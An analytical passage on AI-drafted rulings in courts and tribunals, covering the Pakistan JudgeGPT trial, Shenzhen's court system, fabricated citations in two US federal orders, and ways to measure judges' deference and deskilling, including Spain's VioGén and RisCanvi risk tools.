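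The amount of explanation required can instead depend on the outcome. A tribunal could require full reasons whenever a member refuses a late appeal and a single line when she accepts one, regardless of the recommendation. This puts the effort where a mistake does most harm, but it also tilts decisions towards acceptance, because accepting is quicker. For late appeals, the tilt costs the agency some money. In bail cases, it could do far more serious harm to a victim, so a court might prefer to require full reasons for release as well as detention when the charge is violent.

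Courts also have a legitimate interest in learning whether departures do any good. An adjudicator could tick a box in every case to record that she agreed with the tool, relied on a fact it didn't have, weighed the same facts differently, or had another lawful aim. This takes a few seconds whether she agrees or departs. With enough cases, a bail court could see which kinds of departure improve on the tool. It should use the results for training and not for discipline, because the figures for any one judge will probably be too uncertain to support a fair accusation.

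Under these rules, a member who accepts the late appeal despite the message on her screen would write one line and tick a box. If she refused it, she would have to tell the man why his illness and the phone call weren't enough, and repeating that his daughter came to visit wouldn't be an adequate explanation.

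## Drafting reasons with an AI system

If a tribunal member refuses a late appeal, a language model could write her explanation in seconds. Whether she should let it do so depends partly on what she would have learned by writing the explanation herself.

### Opinions that won't write

American judges sometimes say that an opinion "won't write", meaning that they have reached a conclusion but can't find reasons that support it when they try to explain it. Suppose the member has decided to refuse the appeal because the man's daughter could have contacted the agency for him. She types "His daughter visited most days and knew about the deadline", but stops because nothing in her notes shows that the daughter knew. She has to go back to the file, ask the daughter or change her mind.

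A language model would probably have no difficulty at this point. If the member asked it to draft a refusal, it might write that the claimant "had regular contact with a relative who was in a position to assist him". That is more or less true and sounds like a reason, so a fluent draft can give reasons for a result that nobody has reasoned to. To catch the problem, the member would have to notice what the sentence leaves out, which is much harder than noticing that she has nothing to write.

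Lawyers face the same problem. Law schools promise to teach students to think like lawyers. In *What We Lose When Lawyers Let LLMs Write*, Mukherjee and Chakrabarty (2026) ask what happens to that skill when language models do the writing. Arun Subramanian, a federal judge in New York, suggested in September 2026 that law firms consider having a human prepare the first draft, mainly because he was worried about the training of young lawyers. Duane Morris' *AI Drafting And Junior Lawyer Training* (2026) adds that a lawyer needs experience to notice what is missing from an AI-generated argument.

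Writing reasons can reveal that a conclusion has no support in the file, but not that a well-supported conclusion had a different real cause. The federal judges in the war crimes experiment wrote respectable reasons that never mentioned the defendant's character, although it had apparently swayed them. Judges whose clerks write the first draft have long decided cases without this check.

### Who decides first

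A judge can decide the outcome and then have the system write it up. Rodriguez, the Texas judge, sometimes does this in areas of law he knows especially well, according to Wu. The decision is then the judge's own, but the judge doesn't test it by writing out the reasons, and the model will write up a weak decision as readily as a strong one. Patterson, the Florida chief judge, told Wu that once he has a draft he can "plus it up" with relevant facts and further case law. That saves time, but a judge who adds facts to a ruling that is already drafted may tend to look for facts that fit it.

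The member can recover much of the test by writing the part where she weighs the facts and leaving the rest to the system. Most of a three-page refusal of the late appeal would set out the dates, the rule and the procedure. The decision itself might take one paragraph, on why the hospital stay and the phone call didn't amount to good cause. If she writes that paragraph, she will probably discover that she doesn't know what the daughter knew. She could also ask the system for a ruling the other way. If the acceptance reads as well as the refusal, she has no reason to prefer either for its prose.

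A judge who receives the draft before she has decided is likely to move towards it, as people did in the experiments on viewing order, and disagreeing with it also takes her longer. Courts in the Chinese city of Shenzhen cut the preparation of documents from an hour to less than five minutes, according to Xinhua's *China's local judicial systems embrace AI to improve efficiency*. If a judge there disagreed with a draft dismissing a claim, writing her own ruling would take about 55 minutes longer than signing the draft. A system can save her most of that time by producing the opposite ruling on request. This feature is cheap, and any court that shows judges a draft first should insist on it. It doesn't reduce anchoring, however, because she has still read the dismissal first.

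A person who only approves a machine's decision might catch a wrong date or an invented case. A lawful refusal that gives too little weight to the phone call contains no such error, so Schwartz's discretion flattening would be hardest to notice there.

### The Pakistan experiment

The largest experiment on judges and language models took place in Pakistan's trial courts, which have long queues and little research or drafting support. The country has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union. Mehmood and colleagues worked with the judiciary to build JudgeGPT, an assistant that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 models and is unrelated to the paper of that name by Ferrari and colleagues. For each question, the assistant searched about 129,000 Pakistani rulings and statutes and gave the model the ten most relevant passages, which judges could open from footnotes to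 check the answer.

The 1,559 judges who took part were volunteers and made up about half of the country's trial judges. The researchers divided them at random into three groups:

| Group | Judges | Access to JudgeGPT | Course | Extra log-ins per judge | Extra prompts per judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted training | 1,197 | Yes | How to use JudgeGPT in court work | 56 | 212 |
| General training | 180 | Yes | Technology and law | 10 | 25 |
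| Control | 182 | No | Technology and law | – | – |

Each course had six lectures. In the targeted course, judges practised research, summarising and drafting with the tool, and learned to check its answers for invented citations. Judges who had the tool without this training used it far less, so buying licences alone may not change much.

About 55% of the control group later said that they used generative AI in their judicial work at least once or twice a week, and detection software classed about 15% of the text in their rulings as AI-generated. The experiment therefore measures the effect of adding an official tool and training in courts where many judges could already use a public chatbot.

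#### More cases resolved

The most quotable result is that courts resolved 6.3% more cases. Pakistan publishes its court records by district and not by judge, so Mehmood and colleagues could not get this figure by comparing the three groups. They instead compared districts by the share of their judges who received the tool and targeted training in the first wave, in March 2024. The median share was about 20%. They estimate that a district with this share resolved 1,848 more cases in 2024 than it would have with no such judges, against an average of about 29,200.

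If a fifth of the judges produced the whole increase, each of them must have resolved roughly 32% more cases (6.3 / 0.2). Yet judges with targeted training had logged in only about 60 times by the fortieth week, or one and a half times a week. Such light use seems unlikely to have raised a judge's output by a third, so something else may have contributed. Volunteers were chosen at random to get the tool first, but the number of volunteers in each district wasn't random. Districts with many keen judges may have been improving anyway, although Mehmood and colleagues found only small differences between districts in the years before the tool arrived.

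The appendix also lists the "share" of treated judges with an average of 1.68 and a maximum of 48, although a share can't exceed 1. This may be a labelling mistake, but the headline figure depends on that variable, and the paper's estimate of $38.50 saved for every dollar spent depends on the headline figure. Somebody should clear up the discrepancy before courts plan budgets around that figure.

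Treated judges reported spending about the same weekly hours on legal research and judgment writing as the others. If they finished more cases in those hours, each case got less of their time. Courts in Pakistan therefore seem to have used the saved time to get through the queue, which is McCormack's main concern, rather than to think longer about each case.

#### Appeals and the quality of writing

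Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases fell by less than 1%, a change barely distinguishable from zero. If the faster rulings had been careless, losing parties might have appealed more often. These appeals went to other judges within the trial-court system. Mehmood and colleagues couldn't yet see how often higher courts reversed the rulings, which may take several years to become clear.

To measure quality, the researchers collected rulings that judges had written before and after the course and had a language model compare each judge's earlier and later work without labels showing which was which. The model rated the later rulings better 59% of the time for judges with the tool and targeted training, against 42% for the control group. Because a model might favour prose that another model has polished, two Pakistani lawyers also rated 90 pairs. They agreed with the model about 71% of the time,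 nearly as often as they agreed with each other (73%). This suggests the measure is fairly reliable, but the analysis included only 259 judges, and one of the paper's own tests can't rule out that the improvement was due to chance.

Length and readability hardly changed. The number of statutes and precedents that judges cited fell by about three, from an average of just over seven, but this estimate is very uncertain. The result deserves a follow-up because a ruling can become clearer while relying on less law.

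#### Did the judges do their own reasoning?

Targeted training led judges to use the tool more for improving text they had already written and for summarising documents, and less for open legal questions. The course had warned them that such questions often lead to invented answers. Still, across all judges who used the tool, open questions made up an average of 40% of a judge's conversations, compared with 17% for improving text and 15% for writing new text.

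Mehmood and colleagues also sorted the prompts by how much of the decision the judge delegated, which is the closest their results come to measuring independent reasoning. Nearly 60% of prompts asked for information about the law. In about a fifth, the judge had already made the decisions and wanted the system to write or edit the text. In another fifth, the judge delegated something substantial, such as the outcome or the reasoning. One judge asked whether a man accused of smuggling was entitled to bail. Another described a quarrel between two brothers over their late father's business and asked what the "fate" of the case should be.

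The training seems to have increased the share of prompts in which the judge had already decided. This is encouraging, as it suggests that a short course can move judges towards deciding before they ask the tool. But a prompt shows only what a judge asked. The judge with the bail case may have wanted to check her own firm view, or she may have copied the answer into her order. Telling these apart would require a record of what judges thought before they asked and a comparison of their rulings with the tool's answers, neither of which is in the main results.

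The paper concludes that judges don't appear to use JudgeGPT as an autonomous decision-maker. That fits most of the prompts but is generous overall, because a fifth of them handed over a central part of the judge's job. The experiment is good evidence that judges will use a drafting tool if someone teaches them how, and moderate evidence that courts then resolve more cases. Appeals and prose quality can't show whether the judges still reasoned for themselves, because a judge who signed excellent drafts without thinking would do well on both.

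### What the human does in four systems

Learned Hand is an American start-up that makes an AI tool for judges. In April 2026, the company told Wu that trial courts in ten states and the Michigan Supreme Court were using the tool. The Los Angeles County Superior Court is running a one-year pilot, limited to certain civil motions. Jessner, one of the judges testing the tool, asks it for the controlling authorities on a question. The decision is entirely the judge's as long as she settles the outcome before she asks for a draft. However, Wu's account describes that order as the judges' own practice, and they could skip it on a busy day unless the software requires a decision before it drafts a ruling.

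The British government has announced plans to develop AI assistants for the Crown Court, which tries serious crimes in England and Wales. According to Suttle's *Judge Dread?* (2026), they are meant to support "research and case analysis". On that description, juries would still decide guilt, and judges would still rule on the law, pass sentence and write their own remarks. But "case analysis" could mean either a timeline of the evidence or an opinion on how strong the prosecution's case is. The government should say which it means, because an opinion would give the judge advice on the case itself.

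Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reports that an AI system used by Shenzhen's courts analyses the facts, identifies the issues, finds precedents and generates the reasoning of the judgment. The courts had already used it in 95% of civil, commercial and administrative cases. Judges review and modify its output, and make the ruling. Fu Luqi, a senior judge, said it helps her ask more pointed questions at hearings. In one case it flagged inconsistencies in loan agreements, which she then raised with the parties. This is a good use of such a system, because the parties could respond to what it had found.

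The speed of the work raises the question of how carefully judges review the drafts. In the first months after the launch, apparently in 2024, civil and commercial judges each finished an average of 49 cases a month, up from 33. If a judge spends 176 hours a month on cases, each case took about 5 hours and 20 minutes at the old rate. If the system saves 55 minutes on one document per case, she can finish about 40 cases a month, and she would have to give each case less attention to reach 49. If each case needs two such documents, the time saved on drafting would explain the whole increase. The published figures therefore don't show whether judges are only spending less time on drafting or also giving each case less thought. The court could settle this by publishing how often judges change the generated reasoning, a figure also missing from Ji's forecast.

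The American Arbitration Association, a large private provider of dispute resolution, has gone furthest in deliberately reversing the roles of human and AI. In 2026 it launched an AI arbitration service in which a human arbitrator reviews and validates the AI's output. The association is at least open about this arrangement. Suttle quotes its chief technology officer as saying that the idea is "to let the AI lead".

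Unlike court, arbitration normally depends on the parties' agreement. Two companies arguing over an invoice may sensibly prefer a quick and cheap answer, and the arguments about citizens judging one another hardly apply to them. Posner suggested in the lecture reported by the University of Chicago Law School that AI could first come into wider use in private disputes like these. But it is unclear what the human arbitrator's validation adds. An arbitrator who reads all the papers and forms her own view is doing most of the traditional job, so the service can't save much of her fee. If she only checks that the ruling looks sound, the parties are mainly relying on the machine, and the service should tell them so. Courts may not uphold the result either. Suttle mentions that courts in Quebec recently annulled an award that appeared to be largely AI-drafted.

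In *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)*, Lat proposes that courts try letting a machine rule first in minor cases if the parties consent, with a right of appeal to a human judge. He was about to contest a traffic ticket and would have accepted an immediate ruling from a "judge-bot". His proposal seems better than having a human validate every ruling, because the judge would see only the cases in which somebody objected, and the objector would explain what he thought was wrong. It would work less well for the man with the late appeal, who reads little English and might not realise that he could object.

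### Two orders that skipped review

In the summer of 2025, two federal judges issued rulings containing material that an AI system had made up. In New Jersey, an intern used AI in a securities case before Julien Neals. In Mississippi, one of Henry Wingate's clerks used the AI tool Perplexity in a challenge to a state law against diversity programmes in schools. When Charles Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, demanded explanations, both judges replied that the rulings had not gone through their chambers' usual review, according to Reuters' *2 federal judges say use of AI led to errors* (2025).

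Wingate's order shows how bad an unreviewed draft can be. *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) lists the errors that an appeal court later found. The order named 11 plaintiffs who were never parties to the case, attributed four phrases to the law that it does not contain, and cited declarations from four people who may not exist. Anyone who had compared the order with the case file would have noticed errors within minutes.

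These cases show that a ruling can look ready to issue when no judge has read it. They aren't evidence that review fails to catch errors, because nobody carried out the usual review. Wingate blamed "a lapse in human oversight" and said the draft had reached the public record by mistake. Staff could always file the wrong document, but they used to be able to recognize an early draft by its gaps and notes. A language model's first draft is harder to recognize because it has the form and tone of a finished ruling.

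The state's lawyers pointed out the errors two days later, and Wingate replaced the order with a corrected version. The corrected version casts more doubt on review than the original does, because it still cited a case that doesn't exist when everyone involved knew the document was unreliable. A news site, *Mississippi Today*, had publicly questioned the citation that same month. Wingate called the errors "clerical" and refused the state's request to put the original back on the record.

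In October 2026, the appeal court cancelled a later ruling of Wingate's that had blocked parts of the law, and it sent the case to a different judge. It didn't decide whether the law is constitutional, and it didn't penalise him. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) quotes the appeal court as writing that the district court, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent", had ignored and manipulated the law. The remark is sarcastic, but a court that reviews a signed ruling assumes that the reasons in it are the judge's, and here the appeal court had grounds to doubt that.

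Neals has since banned generative AI from research and drafting in his chambers, while Wingate introduced a procedure for checking drafts. Stricter supervision of staff won't prevent every such error, because judges can make them too. Dechert also reports that an Oklahoma judge admitted using ChatGPT for research, and that an order he drafted cited two cases that don't exist.

Opposing lawyers found the errors in Mississippi because they knew who the parties were and had a reason to read closely. The man with the late appeal has no lawyer. The refusal he receives might contain no invented cases but leave out the phone call, and a search for false citations would not detect that omission.

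### Should judges write the essential parts themselves?

AI-written text now appears in the rulings of higher courts as well. Reason's *Signs of AI Authorship in Federal Appellate Opinions* (2026) reports that Josh Morrow, a lawyer, ran about 2,250 opinions published by federal appeals courts between January and early August 2026 through detection software. The software classed passages in more than 50 opinions as AI-generated. These passages were usually a small part of the opinion but sometimes made up more than half. The software found none in over 300 opinions from January 2022, before ChatGPT came out, so false positives are unlikely to explain the difference. Because the software can only identify who or what wrote the words, the results don't show whether the judges had decided the cases before the passages were written.

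Morrow found this promising and declined to name the judges. The law professor Lawrence Lessig also writes about the rise of AI-written judicial opinions in *Against AI-Shaming v2: Welcome Judges!* (2026). *A quote from Lawrence Lessig* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the core of his general case against shaming people for using AI. Lessig argues that important people constantly have others write for them, and that everyone knows this and nobody minds. If we are going to shame ordinary people for using AI, he says, we should also shame the powerful for using staff.

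Applied to judges, this is close to McCormack's point about clerks, and it succeeds as an argument about fairness. It would be odd to admire a judge whose clerk wrote every word but despise one who used a language model and carefully checked its draft. There is also a practical reason to agree, which is that judges who expect to be embarrassed will hide their use of AI. A court can't find out whether judges decide before or after the draft if they won't admit there was one.

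Law professor Orin Kerr's *Why AI Isn't Like a Law Clerk* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) explains why letting clerks draft judicial opinions has never caused much offence. An academic article is like a jazz solo, where the audience expects the musician's own statement and would feel cheated by a recording. A judicial opinion, by contrast, is a message from an institution. When three judges decide an appeal, the ruling has the same force whichever of them signs it, so it matters little who drafted it.

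Both arguments are about who deserves credit for the words. A judge isn't claiming literary credit, so she does nothing dishonest by signing prose she didn't write. But someone in the institution still has to work out what its message should be. On a three-judge panel, two colleagues can at least object to an incoherent draft, but the tribunal member sits alone and has no colleagues to do this.

Kralik starts from that concern. His rule that judges write the essential parts themselves is meant to preserve independent human judgement. He accepts that a computer can now "arguably do the job of a judge", so the common defence that AI drafts are good doesn't address his objection.

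How far to follow him depends on which part of the ruling counts as essential. Requiring judges to write most of the ruling themselves would be burdensome, and it would condemn much of what judges with clerks have done for a century. Requiring them to write only the paragraph that weighs the deciding considerations would be a modest burden with a plausible benefit, since a judge would find out there if her reasons don't work. Lessig would also have very little to object to under this narrower rule, because the system could write everything else without anyone feeling ashamed. The case for the rule rests on judges' experience of being unable to write an opinion that justifies the decision they had planned, not on experiments, and a court could reasonably drop it if a trial found no benefit.

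For the late appeals, the tribunal could apply the rule only to refusals. If the paragraph takes ten minutes and the member refuses 12 of her 40 files, she would spend two hours on writing that the system could have done in a minute or two. When she accepted an appeal, she would write only her one line. To refuse this man's appeal, she would have to explain in her own words why a person who was in hospital for three weeks, and who says the agency told him he had more time, should have filed 24 days sooner.

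## Checking whether the human still decides and keeps the skill

A tribunal could ask members for a provisional view after every hearing, make them write their own reasons for each refusal, and still not know a year later whether they are deciding the late appeals. A tired member can type a provisional view in ten seconds. In *Accountable Artificial Intelligence*, Busuioc (2020) argues that accountability requires examining both how the algorithm reached its result and what part that result played in the human decision. The human part is harder to examine because a file normally contains only the draft and the signed ruling, with no record of what the member would have done without the draft.

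### Agreement with and without the draft

Suppose the tribunal's members accept 95% of the drafts they see. To interpret that figure, the tribunal needs to know how often members would have reached the same answer without the draft. It can find out by withholding the draft in a random selection of cases and comparing it with the member's ruling afterwards.

Let A be the members' agreement with drafts they see, and B their blind agreement. Then

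share of disagreements that vanish = (A − B) / (1 − B)

In both tribunals, members accept the draft in 95% of files, so after seeing it they disagree in 5 files out of 100. If B, the rate at which members working alone would have agreed with the draft, is 93%, they would have disagreed in 7 files, so 2 of the 7 disagreements (29%) have disappeared. If B is 70%, they would have disagreed in 30 files, and 25 of those disagreements (83%) have disappeared. In the Wisconsin bail trial, about 19% of disagreements disappeared.

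The formula gives a minimum for the share of disagreements that disappear, because it assumes that no member who would have reached the draft's conclusion without seeing it will reject that conclusion after reading the draft. A badly argued draft can have that effect. Suppose it does in 2 of the 70 files where members would have agreed. Then only 3 of the 5 remaining disagreements come from the original 30, so 27 have disappeared, or 90%.

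The comparison also needs many files when blind agreement is high. With 200 files in each group, the gap between 95% and 93% is 2 points with a margin of error of nearly 5 points, so the true effect could be zero. A gap of 25 points would be easy to detect with the same number of files.

Even a large share of vanished disagreements doesn't prove that the drafts did harm. A member who was about to refuse an appeal because she had misread the hospital dates might see the right dates in the draft and change her mind. Another member, who was about to accept because she believed the man about the phone call, might refuse after reading a draft that ignores the call. The formula counts both as vanished disagreements, although the first draft corrected a mistake and the second replaced the member's own judgement.

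The tribunal therefore has to measure correctness too. Two experienced members could reread a sample of rulings from both groups, without knowing which had drafts, and mark whether each ruling got the facts right and dealt with everything the rule requires. If serious errors fell from 12 in 100 to 5 in 100 when members had drafts, the drafts were helping. But the reviewers may disagree about whether a claimant had good cause, and the tribunal shouldn't then count either answer as an error. Schwartz expects discretion to flatten in such cases. The reviewers can only check whether the member considered the phone call at all.

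### Planted errors, time, edits and outcomes

Another check uses appeals that have already finished, so a mistake can't hurt a claimant. The tribunal puts errors into the drafts and counts how many the members catch. If they catch 130 out of 200, the rate is 65%, give or take about 7 percentage points.

The average may not show which kinds of error members miss. Suppose 100 of the planted errors were wrong dates and 100 were omissions, such as a missing phone call, and members caught 90 of the wrong dates but only 40 of the omissions. The overall rate is still 65%, but members proofread well and missed most of the errors a claimant would care about.

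Members also read more carefully when they know about the test, or when one draft in three turns out to be faulty. In ordinary work the rate of serious errors might be one in fifty, and it is hard to stay alert for something that rare. The test should therefore run over several weeks, with most drafts left sound. The sound drafts also help identify members who change everything, and so catch many errors but spoil many good drafts. Some members should work on the same files without a draft. If they overlook the phone call just as often, the draft isn't the cause.

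Time per case is easy to collect and can show that an adjudicator didn't read every file. If she signs 40 drafts in a seven-hour day, she has an average of 10.5 minutes for each. If each file takes 20 minutes to read, she can't have read all 40, even if she says she did. But the average doesn't show how she divided her time. She may have spent 2 minutes on each of 30 simple files and 36 minutes on each of the other 10. That could be a sensible way to work, depending on how she chose the 10. If she chose them because the AI system's drafts looked weak, those drafts determined which cases she thought about closely. Long times don't prove careful reading either, because a file can stay open on the screen while she is away.

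Counting *changes to drafts* would supply the figure missing from Ji's forecast and from the Shenzhen reports. But the count has to separate changes to the outcome, the reasons and the wording, because edits to punctuation don't show independent judgement. Few changes can be a good sign if the adjudicator decided first and told the system what to write. *Get nothing wrong* (Dubois, Faulconbridge and colleagues, 2022), a paper on expertise in law, describes research in which radiologists either ignored an AI system's results or used them unreflectively. An adjudicator who did each half the time could change a moderate number of drafts without ever weighing the system's output.

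Discretion flattening would show up in the spread of outcomes among adjudicators. Suppose adjudicators used to accept between 30% and 70% of late appeals, and a year after the drafts arrived they all accept between 40% and 60%. Chance alone would produce about that much variation among adjudicators who each decide 100 appeals and have the same underlying acceptance rate of 50%, so the real differences between them may have disappeared.

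Greater agreement among members could mean that outcomes no longer depend on who hears the case, as they did in the Miami asylum court, or that every member now gives too much weight to visits from relatives. Cases decided without the tool's drafts help to identify the cause. If members still differ as much as before in those cases, the drafts are producing the agreement. If they agree there too, the cause may be new guidance or a recent appeal ruling, or members may have adopted the tool's approach. This comparison doesn't show whether the shared approach is a good one, so someone has to read the rulings to find out.

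### Spain's two risk tools

Two Spanish systems have well-known agreement figures. Neither concerns a judge's ruling, but both show that an acceptance rate reveals little without other measurements.

Spanish police have used VioGén since 2007 to estimate the risk that a woman who reports violence by a partner or former partner will suffer more of it. An officer fills in a form, and the software assigns one of five levels, from no detected risk to extreme. The level determines how much protection she gets, from occasional discreet checks to a guard at her house. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprinted New York Times investigation, cites officials who say police accept the scores about 95% of the time.

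Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) attributes the figure to a 2014 work by Zurita Bayona, and AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) also traces it to a 2014 study. The officials may have had newer data, or they may have been repeating the old number. The system has changed a good deal since 2014. A 2019 version added a separate estimate of the risk of a lethal attack, which can raise the score automatically, and the number of high-risk cases almost doubled. Police now work under a 2025 protocol for a system called VioGén-2, according to the Spanish Interior Ministry's *Datos Estadísticos Sistema VioGén* (2025).

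Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, words the figure in two ways, saying both that the score stays unaltered 95% of the time and that 95% of officers choose not to alter it. These claims differ, and it would be much better if every officer raised one score in twenty than if nineteen officers in twenty never raised any. Eticas concludes that officers are delegating their agency to the system, which may be true but doesn't follow from the 95% figure.

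Officers may raise the score but not lower it, according to a research poster by Martinez, Garcia and colleagues. The accepted scores therefore include any that officers thought were too high but could not lower.

The officers' own judgement also goes into the score. For *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España* (Martínez Garay, 2025), a team from the University of Valencia and the neighbouring technical university interviewed forensic specialists and two police officers. Both officers said that nearly every item on the form requires a judgement by the person filling it in, such as whether a man's jealousy is excessive or whether sex was forced. An officer who believes a woman is in danger may tick more boxes and get the high score the officer expected. Accepting that score is then partly agreement with the officer's own judgement. The displacement formula works best when the adjudicator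 does not contribute to the output, as with a draft generated straight from the file.

Fear of blame doesn't explain the figure very well either. Martínez Cristóbal (2026), in *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano*, argues that it leads officials to follow algorithms, which is plausible for an official who wants to lower a risk level. But a VioGén officer can only raise it, and if the woman is attacked later, an officer who raised her score has less to fear than one who left it alone. Fear of blame should therefore produce more changes. The officers may have found the scores mostly right, or they may have been reluctant to create work, since a higher level commits the police to more protection. Eticas cites a suggestion that officers question the system less when their workload rises, which is consistent with both that reluctance and haste.

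The figure for blind agreement is missing both here and for RisCanvi, the Catalan prison tool. RisCanvi's reported disagreement rate of 3.2% makes A 96.8%. The table applies the formula to both tools, using several invented values of B.

| If blind agreement were | VioGén (A = 95%) | RisCanvi (A = 96.8%) |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 83% of disagreements vanish | 89% |
| 80% | 75% | 84% |
| 90% | 50% | 68% |
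| 93% | 29% | 54% |

Blind agreement might well be high for VioGén, because most cases are rated low-risk. The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) puts about 85% of more than 100,000 active cases in the low-risk range. An officer who called every case low-risk without reading anything would match VioGén's range about 85% of the time. It would therefore be more useful to report agreement separately for each risk level, and above all for cases in which an officer had some reason to worry.

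VioGén's risk scores appear to be informative, even though some women with low scores were later harmed or killed. The Star reports that 14% of women scored as low-risk, and 8% of those scored as negligible-risk, later reported being harmed again. In a judicial review of 98 homicides of women whom VioGén had assessed, 55 of the victims (56%) had scores in those two levels, which make up about 85% of active cases. The other 15% of cases account for 44% of the deaths, so women with higher scores were killed at more than four times the rate of women with lower scores. This comparison is rough, because the figures for deaths and active cases cover different periods and the 98 homicides may not be typical, but it suggests that an officer can reasonably give the score some weight.

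This doesn't show whether officers noticed danger in any of the 55 cases but kept quiet because the score on the screen was "low". To find out, the police would need to record each officer's view before the score appears. Later events can't fully settle whether the officer or the score was right, either. If an officer raises a score and the woman then comes to no harm, the officer may have been too cautious, or the extra protection may have worked.

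The 95% figure is also not evidence about judges, who receive the scores and may use them when considering restraining orders. In one case that AlgorithmWatch describes, a judge refused a mother's request to stop her husband from seeing their two daughters, partly because of a low score. Seven months later, the husband killed the girls. The Valencia team found very few rulings that mention VioGén, and as far as it could tell, judges weren't generally basing such orders on the score. But the small number of mentions is only weak evidence that the scores have little influence, since a judge can be anchored by a score she never cites.

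Lawyers told the Valencia team that prison staff use RisCanvi to justify decisions they have already made. If staff decide first and fill in the form to match, they will hardly ever disagree with the result, but the tool will not have replaced their judgement. This would be almost the opposite of role reversal. The lawyers represent prisoners and have their own point of view, and the team says it did not interview enough prison staff to judge the claim. Still, the 96.8% agreement rate fits the lawyers' account as well as it fits blind deference.

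Audits of the algorithm don't resolve this. Dribia Data Research's *Auditoria de l'algorisme RisCanvi* (2024) examined the tool's five risk estimates. Ara's *Study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* quotes the Catalan justice department as saying that the external audit it commissioned found a robust predictive capacity, while Eticas' *Automating (In)Justice* concluded that RisCanvi falls short on reliability and fairness. Whichever is right, the tool's reliability doesn't determine whether its users still think for themselves and correct its errors. Eticas also reports that professionals who work with RisCanvi often don't fully understand how it works. This would make it hard for them to know when to distrust it.

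*A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment* (Portela, Castillo and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to what is needed. It asked people, including professionals who use RisCanvi at work, to predict whether released prisoners would return to prison within two years. Some participants then saw the prediction of a machine-learning version of RisCanvi and could revise their own. They moved their predictions towards the algorithm's and became more accurate, so at least some of the disagreements that disappeared were human errors. Participants with relevant training or experience also did better than people recruited online. The predictions did not affect real prisoners, but Catalonia could collect the same before-and-after record in real cases at little expense.

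### When the skill itself fades

All these checks compare a member's judgement with and without the system at one point in time. Over several years they can mislead, because her unaided judgement may change too. Suppose that blind agreement rises from 70% in the first year to 90% in the fifth, while agreement with drafts stays at 95%. The share of disagreements that disappear when members see the draft falls from 83% to 50%, which the tribunal may take as an improvement. But its members may have read so many drafts that they now reason the same way even without seeing one, or they may have forgotten how to look for what the drafts leave out.

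Deskilling is the loss of an ability through lack of practice after a machine takes over the work. The best-known recent evidence comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) reports on four Polish centres that began using AI at the end of 2021. The AI marks possible growths on the video while the doctor examines the bowel. The 19 doctors in the study had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

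The study compared examinations done *without* AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the introduction and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after it. The drop of 6 percentage points has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

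Whether the doctors lost skill is much less certain. Nobody randomly assigned patients to the earlier or later period, so the later ones may have had fewer adenomas. The centres were also busier, with 1,382 examinations in the later period (including 734 with AI) against 795 in the earlier one, and hurried doctors find less. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months before. If the tool helps, something else had probably changed, unless the doctors' own searching had declined so much that the tool couldn't make up for it.

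Three months is also a short time in which to lose an ability built up over 2,000 procedures. The doctors may instead have become used to waiting for the marker and looked less carefully when it wasn't there. That bad habit might disappear after a few weeks of unaided work, whereas a lost skill needs retraining, though the difference hardly matters to the patient being examined. A convincing replication would randomly assign doctors or centres to AI, keep their workload steady and follow them for longer.

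### From adenomas to late appeals

No comparable measurement of judges or tribunal members seems to exist. Martínez Cristóbal writes that officials who constantly delegate analysis to AI gradually lose their capacity for critical thought, but the article draws on legal sources, audits and earlier research, and doesn't test anyone's ability. Dubois and colleagues describe law firms where lawyers who used to search leases for particular clauses now leave that to software and take on new tasks, such as teaching the software what to look for. These illustrations suggest that lawyers get less practice at some tasks and more at others, but they don't show whether a lawyer who stops reading leases gets worse at reading them.

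The colonoscopy result applies best to the parts of adjudication that resemble searching. A member looking through a file for a missing letter is doing something like a doctor looking for a growth, and if highlighting always shows her where to look, she may well become less thorough without it. A tribunal therefore has reason to test for the effect, but not to assume how large it is.

Weighing is a different kind of work from detection, and we can learn little about it from the medical evidence. Nothing can confirm that a claimant had good cause in the way a laboratory can confirm that a growth was an adenoma. The ability to weigh may last longer, since people judge each other's excuses every day outside work, but its loss could also go unnoticed for longer, because there is no detection rate to fall. Hearings may protect the skill to some extent. A member who still questions claimants practises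 judging whether they are telling the truth, whatever the system drafts afterwards, while a member who only reviews papers gets no such practice.

Members can lose some skills without harm. If they forget how to count the days between two dates, a computer can do it, and a claimant can check the result on a calendar. The skills worth protecting are those the tribunal needs when the system is wrong or fails to raise an issue, such as noticing that nobody has asked about a relevant phone call.

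### Unaided cases and new members

The obvious remedy is regular work without drafts. A tribunal could withhold the draft in one file out of ten, chosen at random, and use the same files to measure blind agreement. The cost is considerable. If a file takes 10.5 minutes with a draft and an hour without one, a queue of 40 takes 10.3 hours instead of 7, and claimants wait longer. (Some of that difference may be an illusion, if 10.5 minutes was never enough.)

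In the Polish study, the doctors did 648 of their 1,382 later examinations (47%) without AI. That is far more unaided practice than one case in ten, yet their detection rate in those examinations still fell. If deskilling caused the fall, practice alone didn't prevent it. If the workload or the patients caused it, the study isn't evidence for or against unaided practice.

Practice probably works better with feedback. After a member has ruled on a file without a draft, a colleague could read her ruling and tell her what she missed. She could then compare it with the stored draft, as each would sometimes include points the other lacked. To see whether any of this works, the tribunal could give its members a set of closed files once a year, without drafts, and have reviewers mark the results as before. The files would need to be new each time, because members will remember the old ones, and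 of similar difficulty. If unaided work gets worse while the aided rulings stay good, the tribunal has become dependent on the system, and it should know that before the system fails or the supplier changes it.

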